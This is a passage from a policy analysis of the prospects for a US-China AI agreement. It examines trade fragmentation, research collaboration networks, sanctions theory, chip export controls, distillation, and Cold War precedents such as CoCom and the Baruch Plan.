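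The index also compares international activity with domestic activity, so it isn't designed to detect blocs. If an American shop starts buying its chairs from Vietnam instead of China, the chairs still cross a border. During the Cold War, goods trade grew substantially as a share of the world economy, even though trade between East and West fell far behind trade within each bloc. A high level of globalisation therefore can't rule out a world divided into blocs.

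Altman and Bastian find that only 4–6% of goods trade, new investment projects and cross-border mergers shifted away from geopolitical rivals over the past decade. Most of this went to countries not firmly aligned with either side, such as India and Vietnam, according to NYU Stern. Direct business between the United States and China shrank much more.

| Share of the world total | US-China, earlier | US-China, 2025 | Between the two blocs, 2025 |
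|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade | 3.6% (2015) | 2.0% | 12% |
| New foreign investment projects | 3.9% (2005) | 0.7% | 5% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 1.5% (2016) | 0.4% | 3% |

The US-China share of goods trade fell by about a quarter between 2024, when it was 2.7%, and the first nine months of 2025. Russia and Europe have split more sharply, with the share of the EU's international flows that involve Russia falling by 74% since the invasion of Ukraine.

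These two ruptures account for most of the recent division. Altman and Bastian also used UN votes to measure the average political distance that traded goods travel. It has fallen since 2021, as one would expect if countries were shifting trade toward friendly countries. But 89% of the fall disappears when they exclude trade between the United States and China and all trade involving Russia. Gopinath and colleagues found that their own result held when they excluded the United States and China, so Russia probably explains much of it. They also noted that Russia's trade with the euro area had collapsed while China's share of Russian trade had more than doubled.

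Semiconductors and other AI-related products drove 42% of the growth in world goods trade in the first three quarters of 2025, according to NYU Stern. Over the same months, American exports to China fell by 22% and Chinese exports to the United States by 17%. The AI boom is therefore raising world trade without reversing the decline in trade between the two main AI powers, and American chip controls keep some of the most valuable products out of that trade.

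### What is left between the United States and China

For an AI agreement between two countries, the trade between them matters more than total world trade. In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of losing trade worth 1 a round lowered the minimum weight *w* that governments must put on the future from 0.50 to 0.40. If trade is worth *t* a round, this threshold is 2/(4 + *t*). If *t* has shrunk in proportion to the US-China share of world trade, from 1 to about 0.56, the threshold rises to 0.44. Trade would then have lost somewhat less than half of its effect on the threshold.

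Their remaining dependence is also larger than direct trade suggests. China supplied 22% of American imports in 2017 and only 9% in the first nine months of 2025. But in data up to 2024, Altman and Bastian found no meaningful decline in the Chinese-made share of what Americans consume. Factories in other countries, especially Southeast Asia, are using more Chinese parts in the goods they send to America. Gopinath and colleagues call such countries "connectors". They found that nonaligned countries that gained a larger share of American imports had typically also taken a larger share of Chinese exports and received more Chinese investment.

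Indirect trade gives both governments a reason to avoid a complete break, but threatening to cut it off is a clumsy way to enforce an agreement. Washington can put a tariff on Chinese laptops within days. To stop buying Chinese components inside Vietnamese laptops, it would have to trace them and start a dispute with Vietnam, which has broken no agreement. A threat to do that over a hidden training run isn't very credible.

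Few countries linked the Cold War blocs through trade. In 1950 the two blocs produced about 85% of the world's output, and the nonaligned countries were mostly poor. During the Cold War, trade between East and West fell by about two thirds relative to trade within the blocs, and trade involving nonaligned countries fell by 37%. Since 2022, trade involving nonaligned countries has kept pace with trade within the blocs.

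Still, the Cold War gap took at least five years to become significant and more than a decade to reach its widest point. Gopinath and colleagues warned that the latest gap was not clearly different from the Cold War's at the same early stage. Their trade data ended in September 2023, and later evidence is mildly reassuring. Altman and Bastian found that goods trade stopped shifting towards political friends in 2024 and that the shift had not resumed by September 2025. A new crisis, over Taiwan for example, could quickly restart it.

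### What the division costs

*Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (World Economic Forum, 2026) estimates that fragmentation now costs $213–307 billion a year, or 0.2–0.3% of world output. In the worst case, the loss reaches $6.9 trillion, or 6.4%.

Both figures come from an economic model, so they depend on what the modellers compared. *Is global trade and financial fragmentation here to stay?* (Tannebaum, Borden and Oosthuizen) defines the present cost as the effect of restrictions in force by March 2026, measured against the growth that forecasters expected before the new restrictions began in early 2025. This measure therefore excludes costs already in those forecasts, such as the effects of the 2018 tariffs. It also excludes the direct costs of the wars in Europe and the Middle East. NERA, the consultancy that did the modelling, included tariffs and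 assumed that restrictions on investment and payments make economies less productive.

The worst case assumes that East and West stop dealing with each other entirely. Tannebaum and colleagues call this outcome increasingly likely, but the model doesn't estimate its probability. The World Economic Forum's *Economic Costs of Fragmentation Could Eclipse Those of 2008 Financial Crisis* (2025) had put the worst case at $5.7 trillion. The modellers also updated their assumptions about tariffs and retaliation, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the world deteriorated in between.

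Part of the present cost has little to do with blocs. The Forum stresses that tariffs and investment restrictions now affect trade among the United States and its allies in the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea. An American tariff on Canadian steel, for example, makes the world poorer without dividing it into blocs, and may even weaken the American bloc. NERA estimates that existing policies reduce growth by 0.3–0.4 percentage points in the West but only about 0.1 in the East and neutral countries.

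If the blocs separated completely, countries outside them would lose the most, 10.7% of output, because trade makes up more of their economies. Middle powers therefore have a strong economic reason to keep the superpowers talking, whatever they think about AI. The United States and China would also lose a great deal, so the threat of a complete break is more serious than their current direct trade suggests. But a government would be unlikely to carry out that threat over a small violation of an agreement.

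### Whether the world is at its most divided since 1975

Fernández-Villaverde, Mineyama and Song (2024), in *Are We Fragmented Yet?*, reached a gloomier result by looking beyond trade. They combined 16 indicators in four groups:

- Trade, including tariffs and the number of trade restrictions.
- Finance, including foreign investment and capital controls.
- The movement of people and ideas, including migration and patents.
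- Politics, including conflicts, sanctions and UN votes.

One index of fragmentation uses a statistical model to estimate what several indicators have in common, because fragmentation can't be observed directly and each indicator measures it imperfectly. The index fell after the Soviet Union collapsed, rose after the 2007–08 financial crisis, and has since reached the highest level in a series that begins in 1975. A separate index for trade didn't rise much after the crisis and has climbed only in about the last eight years.

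In slides discussing the paper at a Dutch central bank conference, the economist Lukas Hack (2024) questioned whether the index measures the level of division at all. The model removes a long-run trend from each indicator, leaving only deviations from that trend. If trade grew steadily from 20% to 60% of the world economy over 40 years and then stayed there, it would be at its highest level but below its trend, so an index of deviations would show growing division.

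Hack also pointed out that some policy indicators cover only the later years. The count of trade restrictions starts in 2009 and the measure of capital controls in 1995, so the model lacks these measures for the 1970s, when governments may have restricted trade much more. Some series also end early, including the one for tariffs, which stops in 2014, four years before the US-China tariff war.

The index is good evidence that the long rise in openness stalled and that several kinds of division have grown together, but poor evidence that the world is more divided now than when the Soviet Union existed. Its most useful lesson for AI may be that political ties can worsen while trade in goods continues, since that trade doesn't require governments to exchange information about dangerous models.

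### How far AI research has divided

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines which countries' researchers wrote papers together and which cited each other, using 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021.

Large countries tend to write more joint papers because they produce more research, so judging how much a partner matters to a country also requires looking at the partner's share of that country's international collaborations. In 2021 researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. Those papers made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and about 15% of Tunisia's, so France mattered more to Tunisia than to Italy.

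Gallo and colleagues therefore built a null model, which is a picture of what the network would look like if countries chose their partners at random. For each year they generated 500 artificial networks. On average, these gave every country its real number of joint papers and its real number of partner countries, but shuffled who worked with whom. They then calculated

*z* = (actual papers − expected papers) / standard deviation

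for each pair of countries. If the random networks gave two countries 1,000 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and they actually wrote 1,500, *z* would be 2.5. Gallo and colleagues counted a tie as significant when *z* averaged more than 2 over 2017–21.

By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries on several continents. China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan, although China and the United States had similar numbers of international papers overall. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. Since 2000, both their joint papers and their citations of each other had fallen further and further below the expected level.

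However, they have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number kept growing through 2021, though more slowly than the random networks predicted. Suppose the actual number rises from 100 to 1,000 while the expected number rises from 120 to 2,000. Collaboration has then grown tenfold but dropped from 83% of the expected level to 50%. For AI safety, the raw number probably matters more, because a thousand joint papers mean that many scientists know someone in the other country they can ask a question.

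Gallo and colleagues interpret the trend as the two countries holding back. That may be true of the later years, but the trend began around the time China joined the World Trade Organization, when relations were getting closer, so worsening politics can't explain how it started. The null model also doesn't account for distance, language or research topics. Another possible explanation is that Chinese AI research grew faster than its researchers could form ties with Americans.

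Other countries didn't divide along the lines of their alliances. Among the 30 countries that produced the most AI research, they moved as follows between 2000 and 2021:

| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

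Researchers in South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were drawing closer to China, even though South Korea and Singapore helped found the American-led Pax Silica and Taiwan depends on American military support. Some of these classifications depend on the method. Australia, for example, moved closer only to China in the main analysis, but closer to both China and the United States in one of the checks. The broad pattern held up under two other null models.

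Countries with growing ties to both sides could host joint work on safety tests or verification, since their researchers already know people in both places. Japan and Canada look especially suitable because they are close American allies whose research ties with China were also growing. Their alliances with the United States could make a joint project easier for Washington to accept, though not necessarily for Beijing.

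The data on AI papers end in 2021, before the United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls and before ChatGPT made AI a matter of national prestige. Ties may have weakened a lot since then. Altman and Bastian report that reduced scientific collaboration between the United States and China has helped slow the international flow of information since 2021, although they cover all of science, not only AI. The data also leave out AI companies' unpublished work, which includes much of the knowledge about the most capable models.

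### Chinese models in American products

More recent evidence comes from software. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found in March that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Qwen was the largest model family on the site.

Many American companies use Chinese AI models. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that businesses from startups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb uses a version of Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests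 and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, also use Chinese models.

The chairmen regard American companies' use of Chinese models as a threat and want the government to act before it spreads, so they have a reason to emphasise how common it is. They admit that much of the use is hard to track, and the three companies they cite may not be representative. But three well-known American companies would be unlikely to build products on Chinese models if the two countries' AI industries had really separated.

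Knowledge also flows from the United States to China. The chairmen say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If so, this copying is one of the remaining links between the two industries, and it makes cooperation between their governments harder.

Open-weight models do little to sustain an agreement. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, so Beijing would lose no sales if they stopped using Chinese models. Beijing can't take back a downloaded model and could at most withhold the next one. The chairmen mention reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If American companies came to rely on regular updates, China would gain some leverage,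 but Washington would also have more reason to push the models out.

These models also create a shared danger, because a hidden flaw in a widely used Chinese model exposes both American and Chinese customers. The chairmen cite a finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and warn that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A criminal could use such a model against a hospital in either country. Both governments therefore have a practical reason to share tests of open-weight models and warn each other about flaws. Neither would have to reveal secret weights to do so, because the weights of these models are already public.

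## How sanctions and chip controls affect the chance of agreement

Economic pressure rarely makes a rival give up something it considers important. American chip controls have left China with far less computing capacity than the United States, but Washington hasn't used that advantage to get Beijing to accept limits on AI. The controls also haven't stopped the two governments from talking. Whether the controls could help produce an agreement depends largely on whether Beijing believes that restraint would get them lifted, and so far it has little reason to believe that.

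### How pressure can help or hurt

Sanctions and chip controls deprive a government of money or technology, and it may make concessions to have them lifted. Even if it concedes nothing at first, the country that imposed them can offer to lift them in later negotiations. Chip controls also slow the target country's AI development. If American officials worry less that China will overtake them, they may accept safety rules that delay their own companies. And a state that can't get advanced chips can't build frontier AI, so fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work.

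The same pressure can also make an agreement less likely. Chinese officials may conclude that Washington wants to keep China weak whatever China does, and see any proposal for limits on AI as part of that plan. China can respond by making its own chips, which leaves Washington with less to offer, and by imposing controls of its own. Scientists in the two countries lose touch. Once trade has stopped, neither government can threaten to stop it. In the repeated game described earlier, losing that threat made cheating more attractive. The controls may not even slow the race, because a government with a bigger lead may prefer to extend it.

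### How often sanctions work

The usual starting point is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, which collects cases going back to the First World War. It gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the scores multiply to 9 or more. In the 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, 34% of sanctions succeeded. The rate was about half when the sender wanted something modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30% when it wanted to weaken the target's military or change some other major policy.

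The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this estimate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 of 115 cases classed as successes in the book's 1990 edition.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target never made the concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute, not a sanction | 6 |
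| The evidence doesn't settle the matter | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape's count of five successes in 115 cases is a success rate of about 4%. Elliott replied that the book counted cases where sanctions contributed to an outcome, without claiming that they worked alone. Both counts can therefore be right, because sanctions can help in about a third of cases and be decisive in very few. Pape's count is probably the better guide for AI, since Washington is unlikely to use force to back a demand for limits on Chinese models.

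Both counts leave out many cases where the threat of sanctions was enough, which makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. Those cases have little bearing on the chip controls, because the United States imposed them years ago. The sender's economy was also usually far larger than the target's in these cases, which isn't true of the United States and China.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, explained in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) why rivals are especially stubborn. A government that expects more disputes with the sender worries that giving way now will weaken its position in later ones and invite more demands. An ally expects few such disputes, so it has less to lose by conceding. But governments are keener to sanction rivals than allies, so they use sanctions most often where they are least effective. Drezner compared the two Koreas. In the 1970s South Korea dropped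 its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium when Washington threatened to withdraw support. North Korea proved much harder to influence in the 1990s.

His argument fits into a simple formula. A target gives in if

*qL* ≥ *D* + *eF*

where *L* is what the sanctions cost it, *q* is the chance that the sender will lift them and leave them lifted, *D* is the value of what it has to give up, *e* is the chance of another dispute and *F* is how much the concession would hurt it in that dispute. Suppose *L* is 6, *D* is 3 and *F* is 5.

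| Target | *e* | *q* | Relief is worth | Conceding costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 3.5 | Concedes |
| Rival | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | Refuses |
| Rival that is certain of relief | 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 7 | Refuses |

To change the decision of the rival in the second row, the sender would have to make the sanctions more than twice as painful, raising *L* from 6 to 14.

Most of this research, though, concerns one-sided demands. Under mutual restraint, the United States would limit its own AI too, so China wouldn't necessarily be weaker in the next dispute, and *F* might be close to zero. If *F* is zero, the rival certain of relief would accept, since 6 is more than 3. Chip controls are therefore more likely to help as part of a balanced bargain than as a way to make China stop while the United States continues.

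### Why Beijing has to believe the offer

Halving *q* weakens an offer as much as halving the pain of the sanctions, and Washington's record lowers *q*. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and reimposed the sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia had opened its borders by the early 1990s, but Congress didn't repeal the measure for Russia until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions over human rights.

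China would have reason to doubt a US offer to lift chip controls in return for an agreement on AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated purpose of the controls is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and slow its development of competing capabilities. China can't satisfy that aim without agreeing to stay behind. A president could ask for something else in return, but Congress might not agree. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that some senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China.

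Even the sales that Trump has approved are legally uncertain. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the US government got a 25% share. The government collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that federal law forbids charging a fee for an export licence and that the Constitution forbids taxing exports. A court might accept the arrangement, but if it didn't, the government would lose the payment that Trump had made a condition of the sales.

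### Chip controls and rare earths

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered much more than chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how Washington first blocked the chips needed for frontier AI, then the machines and software for making such chips, and then the components for making the machines. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* notes that the rules also limited the help Americans could give. Since then, Washington and Beijing have repeatedly responded to each other's measures.

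| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| July 2023 | | Announces licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| October 2023 | Closes gaps in the chip rules | Announces licences for graphite |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more Chinese entities | Bans gallium and germanium exports to the US a day later |
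| April 2025 | Raises tariffs; requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| May to July 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restriction | Agrees to resume licensing magnets for US companies |
| September to October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries | Extends rare-earth controls to some goods made abroad |
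| January 2026 | Opens case-by-case licences for the H200 | |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips in other countries | |

Companies adapted quickly to the first limits. Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that fell just under them. The H800 differed from the original chip mainly in moving data between chips more slowly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its language model. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed how it measured chips, which brought the H800 under the controls, so Nvidia designed the weaker H20. The US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in 2025, then approved them a few months later in return for 15% of the proceeds.

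Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of metals, in strong magnets for cars, missiles and much else. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply, so it can stop foreign factories within weeks by withholding export licences. China's October 2025 controls would also have covered some goods that foreign companies made from Chinese materials. Beijing suspended those controls in November under a trade truce, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries.

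The 2025 software deal is the clearest evidence that governments can trade such controls away. American companies wanted magnets, Chinese chip designers wanted software, and each government could quickly tell whether the other was granting licences. If one side cheated, the other could stop granting its own. But the deal only undid recent steps and left the 2022 controls in place. Neither government had to accept limits on AI, which would be much harder to check. Beijing also learned that retaliation works, so from its point of view the natural answer to the next American control is a new control of its own.

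The Commerce Department's latest rule deals with rented computing. Chinese companies can't buy the best Nvidia chips, but they have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Analysts use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a unit for measuring computing capacity.

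Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides substantial computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for substantial computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of computing power. An H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

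Exporters now also need licences to send these AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The licence requirement applies to Singapore even though it helped found the American-led Pax Silica, so membership of that group doesn't guarantee easy access to the chips.

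When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced its rule, it said that renting computing power should not become a way around the limits on shipping chips. That aim is reasonable if the government wants to deny China computing power, but if it wants something to bargain with, rented computing has an advantage over chips because the supplier can switch it off.

In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, rented computing worth 1 a round would work as trade did. China would lose it by cheating, so the lowest *w* (the weight on the next round) at which restraint is at least as good as cheating would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If the same computing comes from chips that China has bought and keeps after cheating, restraint brings 4 a round, while cheating brings 6 at first and 2 a round afterwards. Restraint then requires 4 ≥ 6 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least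 0.5, the same as with no chips. Because chips age, selling them would still lower this threshold somewhat, but less than renting out computing would.

A data centre operator can see who its customers are and roughly how much computing they use, which would help with verification. Washington could therefore offer licences for rented computing in exchange for limits on its use. Beijing might well refuse to depend on a service that Washington could cut off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been few orders because China was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

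Officials already weigh the controls against the wider relationship. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing when he held back restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. New controls evidently don't have to end the talks. The remote-access rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, and he still met Xi Jinping three days later. But an administration that delays controls to protect a trade truce uses some of its leverage on trade, which leaves less for AI.

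### What the controls have achieved

The controls have worked best on chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million, and its main chip does about one seventh as much computing as Nvidia's. In total, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Somala and Bye attribute much of this gap to the controls, because Huawei's manufacturer can't buy the machines needed to make the densest chips. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

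Another Epoch AI analysis, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% (range 3% to 12%) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The analysis used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's buildings and estimated from the cooling how much power the computers could draw. It then combined the power estimate with Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out the likely number of chips. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but no Chinese site reviewed came close to Colossus 2.

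Chinese models are much closer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

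These figures measure slightly different things. China's real lag would be shorter if a Chinese company has a better model that it hasn't opened, and longer if we count the stronger models that American companies haven't released. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Still, three months is a small gap for a country with so much less computing power.

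### Why the models are closer than the data centres

Followers need less computing than the leader did, but this only partly explains a gap of three months. At the rates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, or only about 1.3 to 2.8 in three months. A developer with one fourteenth of the leader's computing, the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2, would have to wait between about eight months and two and a half years for the requirement to fall far enough.

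Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone, however. The computing they rented in 2026 equalled about 12 Horingers, nearly as much as all of Colossus 2, and they also have Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls tightened or smuggled in later. American companies use much of their computing to serve customers and run experiments, rather than putting it all into training one model. A shortage of computing may therefore affect a model's score less than it affects how many people can use the model and how many new ideas its developer can test.

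The most disputed explanation is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. For example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI had paid for the computing behind o1, and the researchers could reuse the answers as often as they liked.

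A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the AI gap between the US and China has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also thought distillation was not the only explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because developers rarely publish what they trained on. Still, it would be surprising if distillation explained all of it, because a student model can't copy everything its teacher can do and Chinese developers also write their own algorithms.

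*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes the capabilities that Chinese developers build themselves from those they get through means such as American models and smuggled chips. The distinction is meant to help assess how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it would slow too, and the United States would lose less from a pause than it fears. If the progress is mostly homegrown, China could catch up within months, and the United States would want China's signature before agreeing to any pause.

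American officials and companies are now trying to close off these sources. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) pointed out that in November they moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Raschka measured the lag too early to confirm or refute that. The rule on rented computing had taken effect only two weeks before, and existing data centres still had more than two months to comply.

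The gaps in chips and models make bargaining harder. In the earlier model of a race for a prize, the two governments had nothing left to bargain over when Washington put its chance of winning at 90% and Beijing thought the odds were even. American officials can now point to the 7% figure for chips, and Chinese officials to the three-month gap in models. Both figures are real, and either government could use its own to justify holding out. If the new controls widen the gap in models to match the gap in chips, the two sides may at least agree about who is ahead, though Beijing could then either settle or race harder.

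### CoCom and the arms treaties

Export controls and arms control have coexisted before. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Its members, who came to include Japan, Australia and most of NATO, agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto an exception. They disbanded it in 1994.

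In those 45 years Washington and Moscow agreed to limit nuclear tests, cap their long-range missiles and eventually destroy some of their weapons. They did so even when the controls caused an uproar. In 1987 Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles.

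Export controls don't rule out agreements between rivals, even on weapons, but that doesn't mean they help. None of the major Cold War arms treaties required the West to relax CoCom's export controls, so the West didn't trade relief from them for Soviet agreement. The controls also predated the treaties by years, so Soviet negotiators were used to them, whereas Chinese negotiators may face new ones just before a summit.

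CoCom made Soviet industry less efficient, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building as many missiles as it wanted, and the superpowers capped those missiles only once they had reached rough parity. Chip controls, by contrast, restrict what an AI agreement would limit, and they are meant to prevent parity. If the Soviet Union accepted limits because it had caught up, successful chip controls could make an agreement less likely. An American negotiator would have to offer China something to make up for remaining behind the United States, such as access to computing or a share in the benefits of more advanced models.

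### CERN and the loss of scientific contact

A break in political relations can also end scientific cooperation that has little military value. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began working with Soviet physicists in the 1960s and agreed in 1967 to run joint experiments at a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov. That cooperation survived the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status, and on 30 November 2024 they let the cooperation agreement with Russia lapse. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN, though others kept it by moving to institutes elsewhere.

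The member states acted in protest against a war, and no chip control or trade sanction forced them to. The loss will probably do little harm to physics, since the experiments continued without the Russians. A similar loss can do more harm to an arms agreement, because governments need scientists on both sides to work out how to verify it. When American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, they had to bring their instruments to the other side's test site and agree on what the readings meant.

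Export controls already affect AI researchers. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on dangers that AI developers should never create. A year later the US Commerce Department put the academy on its blacklist, so American suppliers need a licence to send it controlled technology. The listing doesn't forbid conversation or published research, but a joint project on verification would involve exchanging chips, software and test equipment. A cautious American university may decide not to take part rather than seek legal advice.

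Governments can make exceptions. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international body whose largest partner is Russia. The US Commerce Department could similarly issue a general licence for named projects on AI safety and verification, listing the equipment each may use. This would not give China stronger models, and some people in both countries would still know how to check an agreement if their governments ever wanted one.

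## Agreements between hostile powers from 1946 to 1984

The United States and the Soviet Union made useful agreements for most of the Cold War, including some at times when each thought the other might attack. Most came when relations were improving or already fairly relaxed. The agreements held up best where each side could check on the other without asking permission. The worst violation was a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that both countries had signed during détente with no provision for inspections.

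### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to give it up. A committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, had worked out a way to do this. The committee didn't think inspections would be enough, so it proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a possible military use. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

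Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN, made it tougher. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Americans would hand over their bombs last. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect.

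Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, which were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Suppose the survey would cost the Soviet Union 4 if the Americans then walked away, and the completed plan would bring it 3. If *p* is the chance that the Americans see the plan through, joining pays only if

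3*p* ≥ 4(1 − *p*),

so *p* has to be at least 57%. If smaller, more even steps cut the possible loss to 1, a *p* of 25% is enough. An AI agreement in which China declared all its data centres first, while Washington kept its chip controls until the end, would have the same fault as Baruch's plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar lesson from the researcher Boudreaux, that rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

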